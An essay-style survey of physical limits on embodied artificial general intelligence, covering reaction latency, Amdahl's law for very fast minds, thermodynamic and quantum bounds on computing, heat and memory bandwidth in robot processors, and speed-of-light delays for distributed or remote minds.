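# Physical limits on embodied artificial general intelligence

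## What the question is, and how a body ties thought to the world

An embodied general intelligence is an artificial system that can do most of the mental work humans do and that also senses and acts through a physical machine. The machine may be a humanoid robot, a lorry, or a laboratory of instruments controlled by one program. A purely digital system takes in and puts out only data, so it can write a proof or software but cannot itself move physical objects. The study of physical limits on embodied intelligence concerns how far matter, distance, energy and time restrict a mind with a body, and how many of those restrictions a purely digital system avoids. It draws on computer engineering, control theory and physiology, and on an older argument about what a mind much faster than a human one could accomplish.

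Published definitions differ mainly in how humanlike the machine must be. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines embodied AGI (artificial general intelligence) by human-like interaction and human-level proficiency at open-ended tasks in the real world. It describes five levels, like those for self-driving cars, from helping with a few elementary tasks to doing all tasks without human intervention. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a wider definition that requires only that a system observe physical conditions, intervene in them, and use the outcome to revise what it does next. The team therefore counts a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets, although the controller has no limbs. The wider definition is better for a question about physical limits, since a magnet coil and a robot arm both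 need time and power to act.

Digital and embodied systems both run on matter. Even a purely digital system needs chips, electricity and cooling, and its signals take time to travel. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that this does not make every computer embodied, because computers are Turing machines, idealised devices whose computations do not depend on their physical form. This is right about results, since the same program gives the same answer on a fast chip and a slow one, but wrong about how long the answer takes and how much energy it uses. The paper sets both aside by assuming that computation and energy are abundant. The useful comparison is therefore between systems that must also move matter and systems that need not, since both need time and energy to compute.

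Whether intelligence needs a body is a separate dispute. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on sensing and moving, but concludes that the stronger claim, that a system without a body cannot be general, goes beyond the evidence. Physical limits, such as how fast a robot arm can swing, are the same whether or not intelligence needs a body.

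### One turn of the loop

Someone knocks a cup off a counter and reaches out to catch it. The retina turns light from the cup into nerve signals, which travel to the visual cortex. The brain works out where the cup is going and selects a movement. A command travels down the spinal cord to the arm muscles, which build up force and swing the arm. When the fingers touch the cup, its pressure on the skin starts the next round of signals. Engineers call this cycle the perception-action loop. Latency is their term for the delay between an event and the response to it.

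A robot goes through the same stages with a camera, cables, a processor and motors. For either, the duration of one turn is a sum:

T = t(sensing) + t(transmission) + t(computing) + t(movement) + t(world's response)

Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, break down the delay in more detail, using the example of an animal that catches its foot on a vine. The stretched muscle has to produce a signal, nerves have to conduct it to the spinal cord and back, each junction between cells adds a little time, and the muscle needs time to develop force. They call the total the sensorimotor delay. An inertial delay follows, because a limb has mass and a muscle has finite strength, so the limb cannot reach its new position at once.

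A person catching a falling object takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a change in its speed, according to *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* (Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues, 2013). Recordings from monkeys show that the brain area for visual motion lags about 50 milliseconds behind the change. Turning those signals into a visible movement takes another 100 to 150 milliseconds. The total delay can hardly fall below 110 milliseconds.

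A cup that falls one metre from rest takes √(2h/g) = √(2 × 1/9.81) seconds, or 0.45 s. If the hand starts moving after a delay of 0.2 s, the cup has already dropped 20 centimetres and is falling at 2 metres a second. That leaves 0.25 s for the movement. If the hand can speed up and brake at an acceleration a of twice gravity, it needs 2√(d/a) seconds to travel a distance d and stop. For 30 centimetres that is also about 0.25 s, so the hand barely reaches the cup in time.

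The world affects this total in two ways. The cup's fall overlaps with the body's delays and sets a deadline for them, since the fingers must close within 0.45 s. The cup then takes a moment to settle in the grip, which adds to the total. In other tasks this added time makes up most of the total, as when someone glues the broken cup together and has to wait for the glue to set.

A simple test gives a rough idea of how much of the delay is thinking. In *Validity and reliability of a ruler drop test*, Ferreira, Raimundo and colleagues (2024) had 51 volunteers, with an average age of about 73, hold their fingers open around a ruler and grip it when it fell. Because the fingers were already in place, movement took little of the time. The ruler dropped 32 centimetres on average, which the free-fall formula converts to about 0.26 s. When either of two rulers might fall and volunteers had to close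 only the matching hand, the average drop grew to 43 centimetres, or 0.30 s. The choice added about 40 milliseconds, and perhaps less, since the researchers recorded each mistake as a drop of 61 centimetres. This evidence suggests that choosing between two hands is a small part of the delay.

People can catch a cup despite the delay because the brain sends the hand to where the cup will be. Lacquaniti and colleagues describe muscle activity timed to a ball's expected arrival, whatever height it falls from. In orbit, a ball launched "downward" travels at constant speed, but astronauts moved to catch it too early, even after 14 days of weightlessness, because their brains were still allowing for gravity. Such prediction compensates for the delay without shortening it, and it works only when objects move as expected.

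### A mind ten thousand times faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes his example from *Superintelligence* (2014), an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. With a speed-up factor of ten thousand, meaning that it thinks ten thousand times as fast as a human, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem to it to move very slowly. If a human friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom writes, the mind could watch it sink toward the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

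Three hours is too long for a one-metre fall. The fall lasts 0.45 s, which a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would experience as about 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes. For three hours, the cup would have to fall nearly six metres. The error doesn't change the point, and a larger speedup would more than make up the difference. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* estimates that a mind running at a million times human speed would live through a year every thirty seconds. At that speed, the one-metre fall would seem to last about five days.

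*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a short calculation to argue that a machine could run 10,000 times faster than a brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so this speedup would be possible even if the machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike. The calculation shows that the switching speed of existing chips doesn't rule out the speedup, but it doesn't measure any working system or establish how many steps a useful thought requires.

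If this mind had the hand from the earlier example, which needs a quarter of a second to travel 30 centimetres, it could study the cup for up to 34 minutes of its own time and plan the grip in full detail. It would then have to start the arm and wait another 41 minutes for it to arrive. A human with a 0.2 s delay can catch a cup that falls about 31 centimetres to one side. Without any delay before the movement, including those in the eye and the nerves, the same hand could reach one metre in the time the cup takes to fall, more than three times as far. Beyond one metre, only a stronger arm or a nearer starting point would help.

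### How much of a task thinking can shorten

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, worked out in 1967 what extra processors can do for a program when only some of its work can use them. The same reasoning covers any task of which one part speeds up and the rest does not. Let the task take one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that goes on thinking. If thinking becomes s times faster, that share shrinks to p/s. The remainder, 1 − p, stays as it was. The whole task then runs faster by the factor

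S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Faster thinking does not reduce the task's fixed time. As s grows without bound, p/s goes to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). For example, a robot might spend half an hour planning how to load a van and half an hour loading it. Infinitely fast thought would eliminate only the planning, so the job would take half an hour instead of an hour.

| Share of the task spent thinking (p) | Speed-up of the task if thinking is 10 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
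|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 | 1,000 |

Thinking ten thousand times faster makes a whole task five thousand times faster only if thinking takes up 99.99 per cent of the original time. In a task that took a whole day, everything else would have to take under nine seconds. Searching for a mathematical proof may come close to this. For reaching for a cup, the share of time spent thinking, p, would be only 0.44 even if all 0.2 s of human delay counted as thought, which is far too much, and the speed-up could be at most 1.8.

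Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays fixed, which is an important weakness here. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. A faster mind could likewise change how it does a task, planning a route with fewer trips or getting a grasp right at the first attempt, and so reduce the time that the law treats as fixed. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* traces this advantage back to evolution, noting that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try every variant in the world, while humans can try a "what if" in their heads.

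Thought can replace only some of a machine's physical interaction with the world. *Physical AI* points out that a machine sees only part of the physical state around it and often has to push or probe an object to learn its properties. It also can't easily reset the world after a mistake such as spilling a chemical, whereas a simulation can restart from a saved copy. Better thought can reduce the number of physical trials, in some tasks by a lot, but the formula doesn't give the number that must remain. That number depends on the task, and slow experiments are the hardest case.

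### Hard limits and present limits

A hard limit is a bound that the laws of physics set and no design can pass. A present limit holds for the machines of 2026, but better engineering could move it. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) makes much the same distinction for computing, between physical and technical limits. It also includes logical limits, such as the minimum number of steps any processor needs to sort a list by comparing its items. Logical limits apply equally to robots and purely digital systems.

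The parts of the loop differ greatly in how close they are to their physical limits. Sandberg judges that computing can still improve by many orders of magnitude. Transmission has almost no room to improve, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. An optical fibre carries them at about 70 per cent of that speed, so a perfect cable would cut the delay by less than a third. Movement is limited partly by physics, because a mass needs time to change position under a finite force, and partly by engineering, which determines the strength of the motor. Stronger motors bring quickly diminishing returns. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan calculate that doubling the torque on a limb shortens its swing time by only about 30 per cent.

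Some limits that more intelligence does not remove come from the hardware rather than from physics. A larger model does not make a clumsy gripper less clumsy, but physics allows a better gripper, and a capable mind might design one. It might also avoid large bodies altogether. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, records his suggestion that a very fast mind could cope with a slow world in part by being tiny or virtual. Sandberg's analysis gives some support for being tiny, since response time grows in proportion to size in many physical systems, though a tiny body has less reach and strength.

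Some people expect the physical world to hold back a superior mind. They argue that better thinking won't shorten the time its sensors, limbs and experiments take, so these delays will soon limit how fast it can get anything done. Others expect such a mind to avoid most of these delays through its choice of tasks, tools and bodies, and argue that even a small advantage in thinking can be decisive.

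## Computing power inside a body

The time a robot spends on the computing stage of the loop depends on how many operations its processor can do each second. That number depends on how much electric power the robot can supply and how much heat it can shed. The machines of 2026 operate far below the hard limits on computing, and heat and memory limit what a robot can compute today.

### The ceilings that physics sets

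A computer calculates by changing from one physical state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how fast it can do so. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least the time

Δt = πħ / 2E

to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ elementary steps a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all its mass counts as energy, E = mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. Dividing the work among more gates, the elements that carry out single logical steps, leaves the total unchanged, because each gate then has less energy and runs more slowly.

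A computer running at Lloyd's limit would have to keep 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the energy of a 20-megaton bomb, under complete control, with every particle in a known state. Lloyd explains that in a conventional laptop, nearly all the energy stays locked in the mass of the particles. Each bit also takes up billions of electrons, because that redundancy makes chips reliable and easier to manufacture. Single quantum gates in laboratories already run at the limit, but Lloyd does not promise that a whole computer ever will.

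The Margolus-Levitin bound limits a computer's speed according to the energy it contains. The computer need not use up that energy, so the bound sets no minimum energy use per operation. One joule in the gates would allow 6 × 10³³ elementary steps a second. A current robot processor does about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications and additions a second. Even if each took ten thousand elementary steps, the processor would be more than 10¹⁵ times slower than one joule allows.

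In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The heat is unavoidable because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a memory cell held either 0 or 1 and now holds 0 in both cases, the difference must still exist somewhere. If it has moved to another bit, the computer has not erased it. Otherwise it has passed into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

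Landauer's minimum is the work needed to erase a bit infinitely slowly. Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit within a finite time τ takes extra work proportional to 1/τ. A robot cannot avoid the minimum by cooling its processor. A colder chip releases less heat per bit, but a refrigerator needs energy to move that heat into the warmer room, and even with an ideal refrigerator the total is kT ln 2 at room temperature. These limits do not constrain present machines, which use about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If an operation erased ten bits, Landauer's minimum for it would be 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about three million times less.

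### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none because its output determines its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information when it outputs 0, which could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Reversible computing replaces such gates with ones that can run backwards. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two.

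Reversible gates keep information that accumulates during a computation, and erasing it at the end would use up the energy the gates had saved. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid this. The computer calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing it. This takes roughly twice as many steps and more memory.

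Reversible computing could in principle reduce the energy per operation towards zero, but a reversible program saves energy only on hardware that wastes little, and such hardware has to change state slowly. Jacob Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency* that electronic wires would also have to be superconducting to carry signals reversibly, and that light, the other candidate, has too long a wavelength for the short connections on a chip. Slow, bulky hardware could be easier to use in a large installation with no deadline than in a robot that has to keep its balance.

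### A hundred watts and a gigawatt

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a rough estimate of how much room this leaves for improvement. It estimates that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's bound allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the 2025 figure. For chips of the present kind, the paper cites a much smaller remaining gain, a factor of about 200, from the research institute Epoch.

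Ten erasures is a generous assumption, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of gates, many of which lose information. A chip could approach ten only if its logic were nearly reversible. With ordinary gates, the ceiling would be tens of times lower.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt has roughly ten million times the computing power of a robot that can spare 100 watts for computing, if both use the same chips.

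| Chips | Operations per joule | Robot, 100 W (operations per second) | Data centre, 1 GW (operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10²² | 10 million |
| 200 times better | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10 million |
| Near Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10 million |

A data centre drawing a gigawatt can perform ten million times as many operations per second as a robot computer drawing a hundred watts, if their chips are equally efficient. This ratio stays the same when both become more efficient by the same factor, because operations per second equal power times operations per joule. At these power levels, the robot could narrow the gap in onboard computing only by carrying more efficient chips than the data centre has. It could also use the data centre's computers over a radio link, but this would add a delay.

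The robot's disadvantage can shrink even if the ratio between its computing power and the data centre's stays constant. Near Landauer's limit, the robot's 100 watts would support as much computing as 300 megawatts does with 2025 chips. If catching a cup or wiring a house takes a fixed amount of computing, a robot will at some point carry enough to do it, and the data centre's lead will no longer matter for that job. The lead will still matter in contests, such as trading or war, where success depends on thinking further ahead than an opponent.

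### Getting rid of the heat

A processor turns almost all the power it draws into heat. In still air, a warm surface loses about 10 watts per square metre, by convection and radiation, for each degree it is above room temperature. An adult human has about 1.8 square metres of skin, so a robot of that size would lose about 18 watts per degree. A hundred watts of computing would warm its whole surface by five or six degrees, and a kilowatt would warm it by more than fifty, which could burn a person who touched it. Heat from the motors would raise the temperature further.

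Fans and liquid cooling raise the limit several times over. Human sweat removes nearly 700 watts when it evaporates at a litre an hour, and a robot could cool itself the same way if someone kept refilling its water tank. No cooling system could remove a gigawatt of heat from a body with a surface of 1.8 square metres, though, because the heat flow would be about nine times as intense as the radiation from the surface of the Sun.

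Present robot computers stay well inside these bounds. The Jetson Thor, a computer module for humanoid robots, draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to a 2026 data sheet from its manufacturer, NVIDIA. *LoopQ* (2026) reports tests at the highest power setting, with the fan at full speed, in which the hottest part of the chip stayed at or below 56 °C and the processor never slowed down to prevent overheating. The module would be harder to cool inside a closed torso full of warm motors.

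### Waiting for memory

NVIDIA rates the Thor at 2,070 trillion operations a second for 4-bit numbers, in calculations where the chip can skip many zeros. For the 16-bit numbers that many robot models use, *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) estimates 258 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹² operations per joule at full power. The Thor often cannot reach even that rate because its memory delivers data too slowly.

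A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, from memory. The reading sets a cap:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model in bytes

The Thor's memory holds 128 gigabytes and delivers 273 gigabytes a second. The memory of a B100, a data-centre chip, delivers about 8,000, according to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026). With weights stored in 4 bits each, the caps are:

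| Model | Size | Thor, tokens per second | B100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 68 | 2,000 |
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 7.8 | 229 |
| 200 billion weights | 100 GB | 2.7 | 80 |

People speak two or three words a second, so the largest of these models would generate text on the Thor at about the pace of human speech. Some designs can run faster. A mixture-of-experts model reads only part of its weights for each token, and a small model can draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single reading of its weights. A data centre can use one reading of the weights to answer many users at once, whereas a robot usually has only its own next action to compute.

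Memory bandwidth also limits the models that control robots. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* puts one such model, π0, at 19 runs a second on the Thor, which is slower than most cameras deliver frames. On larger chips, memory bandwidth limits only the part of the model that produces movements, while arithmetic speed limits the image-processing part. On the Thor, memory bandwidth limits both parts because the chip's designers chose a type of memory that uses less power but has less bandwidth.

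*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) shows how much memory speed matters. It calculates the minimum time for one decision by counting, for each block of a model, either the arithmetic time or the data transfer time, whichever is longer. The Thor and a desktop graphics card, the RTX 5090, have similar arithmetic speeds, 250 and 210 trillion operations a second, but the card's memory is more than six times as fast. The calculated minimum is 340 milliseconds on the Thor and 108 milliseconds on the card. The card's measured median was 225 milliseconds, so real delays can be about twice the minimum. At full rated power, a decision made in the minimum time would use 44 joules on the Thor and 62 joules on the card. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* measured a similar trade-off. Among the processors that managed about five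 decisions a second, the Thor used energy most efficiently, and an older desktop card, the RTX 4090, finished the task soonest.

More bandwidth would not remove every delay. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that no single resource accounted for the time that remained after its researchers had optimised the software. Memory limited how fast the Jetson could generate movements, inefficient programs slowed image processing, and the general-purpose processor slowed data preparation. Better programs could therefore reduce some of the remaining delay without new hardware.

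Moving data also takes energy, because wires have to be charged and discharged, and the energy needed grows with the number of bits and the distance. Cannell estimates about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre for fairly reliable signals. Moving 35 gigabytes for each token over 3 centimetres, a typical distance between a large chip and its memory, would then take 0.84 joules. A robot with 100 watts could power about 120 tokens a second, however fast its memory was. To exceed that rate on the same power, it would need to move fewer bits, use weaker signals with more error correction, or have memory much closer to the arithmetic.

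### The brain's twenty watts

The brain stores and processes information in the same place, since a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, both stores a connection's strength and applies it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a sixth of the Thor's maximum. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Over thirty years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule, five times their figure for chips. Estimates of the brain's computing differ by orders of magnitude, so the comparison mainly suggests that chips and brains no longer differ widely in raw arithmetic per joule.

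Cannell argues that the brain's energy use is already within about a factor of ten of the lowest possible for its size. Random noise disturbs signals made of only a few electric charges, so he calculates that an analogue device such as a synapse needs about 100,000 charges to multiply with 8-bit accuracy. At a tenth of an electronvolt per charge, each multiplication takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for these operations across the whole brain, plus up to 1 watt for signals along the nerve fibres. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. If he is right, artificial minds will match the brain's efficiency only when conventional chips have little room left to improve, and a sudden leap far beyond that efficiency is less likely.

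Davidson and colleagues estimate that an operation at the limit would take about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, roughly 50,000 times less than Cannell's figure for a multiplication. Cannell accounts for noise, speed and wiring, which Davidson and colleagues leave out. His method is more realistic for hardware that anyone knows how to build, but his figure for a synapse is not a minimum for digital circuits.

Whether a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human could fit in a human-sized body depends on which limit applies. Cannell holds that power rises in proportion to speed, so his 10-watt brain would need 100 kilowatts. If a normal brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the fast one needs 10¹⁹. That takes a megawatt on 2025 chips and 5 kilowatts on chips 200 times better, but only a third of a watt near Landauer's limit, for the arithmetic alone. A human-sized body in still air can shed a few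 hundred watts before it gets too hot to touch, so such a mind will not fit inside one without a fundamentally different kind of computing.

Cannell's case has weaknesses. His figure for the heat leaving the brain, 1,000 watts per square metre, assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres, but a one-litre sphere has nearly five times that area. Without blood to cool it, such a sphere would settle at around 50 °C in a room at 20 °C if it lost heat only by radiation. That temperature is fatal but too low to boil the blood, which he claims would happen. He also sets aside reversible computing and the question of how well the brain's learned methods suit important tasks. Davidson and colleagues think most of the room for improvement is in software, because evolution found the brain's methods by blind search and people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study. They estimate, with little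 confidence, that training could become between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷ times more efficient than they expected it to be for GPT-6. The brain's low power use also sets no limit on a machine that can draw five or fifty times as much power.

### Are chips close to their limits?

Tim Dettmers, a specialist in running models with less precise numbers, expects hardware to stop improving much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that shrinking transistors improves arithmetic much more than the movement of data, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. A designer could fit enormous arithmetic power on one chip but have no way to keep it supplied with data. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from changes that designers can make only once, such as faster memory and the step from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole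 racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and doubts that even a superintelligence could do much to prevent this.

Dan Fu of Together AI, which sells computing for AI, disagrees with Dettmers. According to the summary of his reply in the company's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. The training figure is good evidence that existing chips could do more. The figure for running models partly supports Dettmers, because arithmetic units waiting for memory count as unused capacity, and better software can recover only some of it.

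The measurements on the Thor fit Dettmers's account of the bottleneck, but they do not establish that it is permanent, as he concludes. Memory bandwidth is a limit today, and the gap between 273 and 8,000 gigabytes a second shows that the Thor's designers gave up bandwidth to save power and cost. Epoch's factor of 200 also implies that current kinds of chips can improve far more than Dettmers allows. If he is right, robots will be affected more than data centres, which can add chips and power stations when chips stop improving.

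In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) makes a broader argument that machine intelligence may not run away exponentially, although he expects it to pass the human level. One reason he gives is that a thinking machine will run into the universe's fundamental limits, though he concedes that these limits are probably much higher for an electronic or quantum machine than for the brain. He adds that complex systems can have limits nobody derives from physics, such as the 100 to 250 stable relationships that human social groups seem to allow. Intelligence may have such a limit too, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that it is far above the human level.

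Yampolskiy (2017) replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the limits exist but may be too far away to matter in practice. The figures for raw computing support his argument, since factors of 200 and three million are both large. His case is weaker when he suggests, with little support, that the constants of physics might change faster than intelligence improves. Large numbers of operations also do not answer Walsh's other point, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Figures in joules do not rule out a limit that comes from the complexity of thought.

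### Whether the material matters

Some recent work holds that a mind depends on what it is made of. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) brings several of these arguments together. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that real information processing needs energy and therefore a material, so identical organisation does not guarantee identical minds. Milinkovic and Aru (2025) go further, arguing that molecular events in a living brain directly shape large-scale behaviour, and that a digital computer, which keeps its program separate from its hardware, cannot reproduce this.

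Thagard's starting point about energy use is plainly right, but it does not show that silicon cannot do what a brain does. Milinkovic and Aru's claim, if correct, would set a different kind of limit, because more computing power would not overcome it. Testing their claim would require identifying a task that brains perform and digital machines fail at, however much computing power the machines have.

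A physical theory of intelligence need not favour any material. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) measures intelligence by the useful work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. It also extends Landauer's bound from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. The resulting lower bound has the same form for nerve tissue and for a graphics chip. By this measure, a material matters through its efficiency, and a robot that irreversibly processes more information than another to do the same job counts as less intelligent.

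*What General Intelligence Requires* raises the possibility that scarcity shaped human intelligence, through the brain's energy needs and the body's limits. The paper leaves open whether AI developed with plentiful computing power lacks something as a result or is simply different. A robot that has to think on 100 watts faces some of the same scarcity. Lerchner (2026), whom *Life as Plasmas* also cites, would not expect this to give the robot understanding because, in his view, a controller with sensors and motors still works on symbols whose meaning people assigned. His objection does not imply any difference in how well the robot performs physical tasks such as catching a cup.

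## The speed of light and the distance between mind and body

Light crosses a body 1.8 metres tall in 6 nanoseconds. A nerve signal moving at about 100 metres a second takes 18 milliseconds to cover the same distance, three million times as long. In a robot that carries its own computer, the time light takes to travel from head to foot is a tiny part of the perception-action loop. Even a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience those 6 nanoseconds as only 60 microseconds. The speed of light starts to matter when the computer is somewhere else, when the mind is spread over a large area, or when it runs millions of times faster than a human one.

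### How far a fast mind can reach

A mind that talks to another mind, or controls a distant hand, has to wait for a signal to go out and an answer to come back. Over a distance d this round trip takes 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. If a human reacts in time t, a mind with speed-up factor s reacts in t/s. An exchange feels immediate to it as long as the round trip takes no longer than that:

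2d/c ≤ t/s, so d ≤ ct/2s

With t at 0.1 s, the limits are:

| Speed-up factor | Through empty space | Through optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 10 km |
| 10,000 | 1.5 km | 1 km |
| 1 million | 15 m | 10 m |

Even a mind running at human speed would notice a slight lag when controlling a robot on the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away over the surface. A mind running a million times faster would notice a lag with a robot at the other end of a large house. If the computer were on board a human-sized robot, the lag would become noticeable only when the mind ran about eight million times faster than a human's.

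The 0.1 s delay is a rough standard, and a mind that tolerates twice the delay can be twice as far from its body. The total wait also grows with the number of exchanges. A fast mind would wait through a thousand round trips in a conversation of a thousand turns, but only one if it sent a single long message and got a single long reply.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a society of "ems", brain emulations that run at different speeds, and uses this limit to work out where they would live. He calculates that ems at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, which agrees with the formula. Slower ems can meet anyone in their city without moving the computers they run on. He expects city centres to house faster ems and those whose work depends on constant contact, although the very fastest would often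 live at the edges. An em whose virtual body is too far from its computer reacts slowly to what happens around it.

Physical transport would seem far slower to such minds than sending data. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a lorry's 20-minute trip across a city would seem to take two weeks, and a seven-month flight to Mars nearly 600 years. Hanson concludes that these minds would produce most goods locally and have little interest in space travel. The 15-kilometre figure would apply to any mind of that speed, emulated or not. His predicted geography is less certain, because it assumes that fast minds gain a lot from frequent conversation, and software might exchange results in bulk instead.

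### Minds too large to act as one

The same trade-off applies inside a single mind, because more computers take up more room and signals take longer to cross it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

S is the number of steps one part of the system can take while a signal crosses the whole. It is about 1 for the human brain, which is 0.1 metres long, sends signals at 100 metres a second and takes a step every millisecond. Sandberg estimated S at between 0.001 and 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999 and expected it to grow. A chip 3 centimetres wide that takes three billion steps a second has an S of 0.3, even if its signals travel at the speed of light.

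Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. Light covers that distance one way in 0.1 s. If one part has to wait for a signal to return from another, the limit is 15,000 kilometres, as in the table.

A mind that has to respond ten times as fast can use only the computers within a tenth of the distance. That is a thousandth of the volume or, for buildings spread over flat ground, a hundredth of the area. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, applies this kind of limit to rivalry between AI systems. When the outcome depends on reacting first, a system cannot keep gaining an advantage by adding computers, because signals from the distant ones arrive too late.

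Sandberg illustrates the trade-off with three imaginary computers. One of them, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but a signal would take 0.12 s to cross it and return, so Zeus as a whole could not react faster than a person. The connections between its processors fill nearly all of the interior, and the processors themselves form a layer only 1,350 metres thick.

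Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Signals between its distant parts take 11 minutes on average, so a round trip lasts about 13,000 times as long as a human reaction. Chronos, a 100-kilometre ball of quark matter, is far smaller, yet it has the highest S of the three because its components would switch on the timescale of nuclear reactions. Nobody knows whether such matter could compute. Still, shrinking a mind does not reduce its signal delays relative to the switching time of its components if they speed up by a larger factor than the distances shrink.

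Sandberg suggests dealing with the delay by building a mind in layers, as in the human brain, where fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement and slower ones intervene when needed. He conjectures that a much larger mind could add more layers and still behave as a single mind, with its lowest levels reacting immediately while its highest levels think slowly.

A large mind could also place copies of itself wherever it expects to need a quick response. Takahashi points out that the copies may then act on different information, and that two theorems limit how well they can coordinate. According to Brewer's CAP theorem, when a network splits in two, copies on either side must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. The second theorem, from 1985, concerns networks in which messages can take arbitrarily long. If even one copy may fail, no fixed procedure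 can guarantee that the others reach agreement in a finite time. Takahashi accepts that in practice the copies can often wait until the fault is repaired, but they then lose the speed they were created to provide.

### A small mind on board or a large one far away

A robot's designer has to choose between computing on board and computing in a distant data centre. At the same efficiency, a data centre drawing a gigawatt has ten million times the computing power of a robot's 100-watt computer, but the robot has to wait for the signal to travel there and back. If the data centre's computing time is negligible, it gives the faster answer whenever the round trip is shorter than the time the robot would need to compute the answer itself. For a robot on the Moon that needs ten seconds to plan a route, it is better to use a data centre on Earth, with a round trip of about 2.6 seconds, provided that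 nothing important changes in the meantime.

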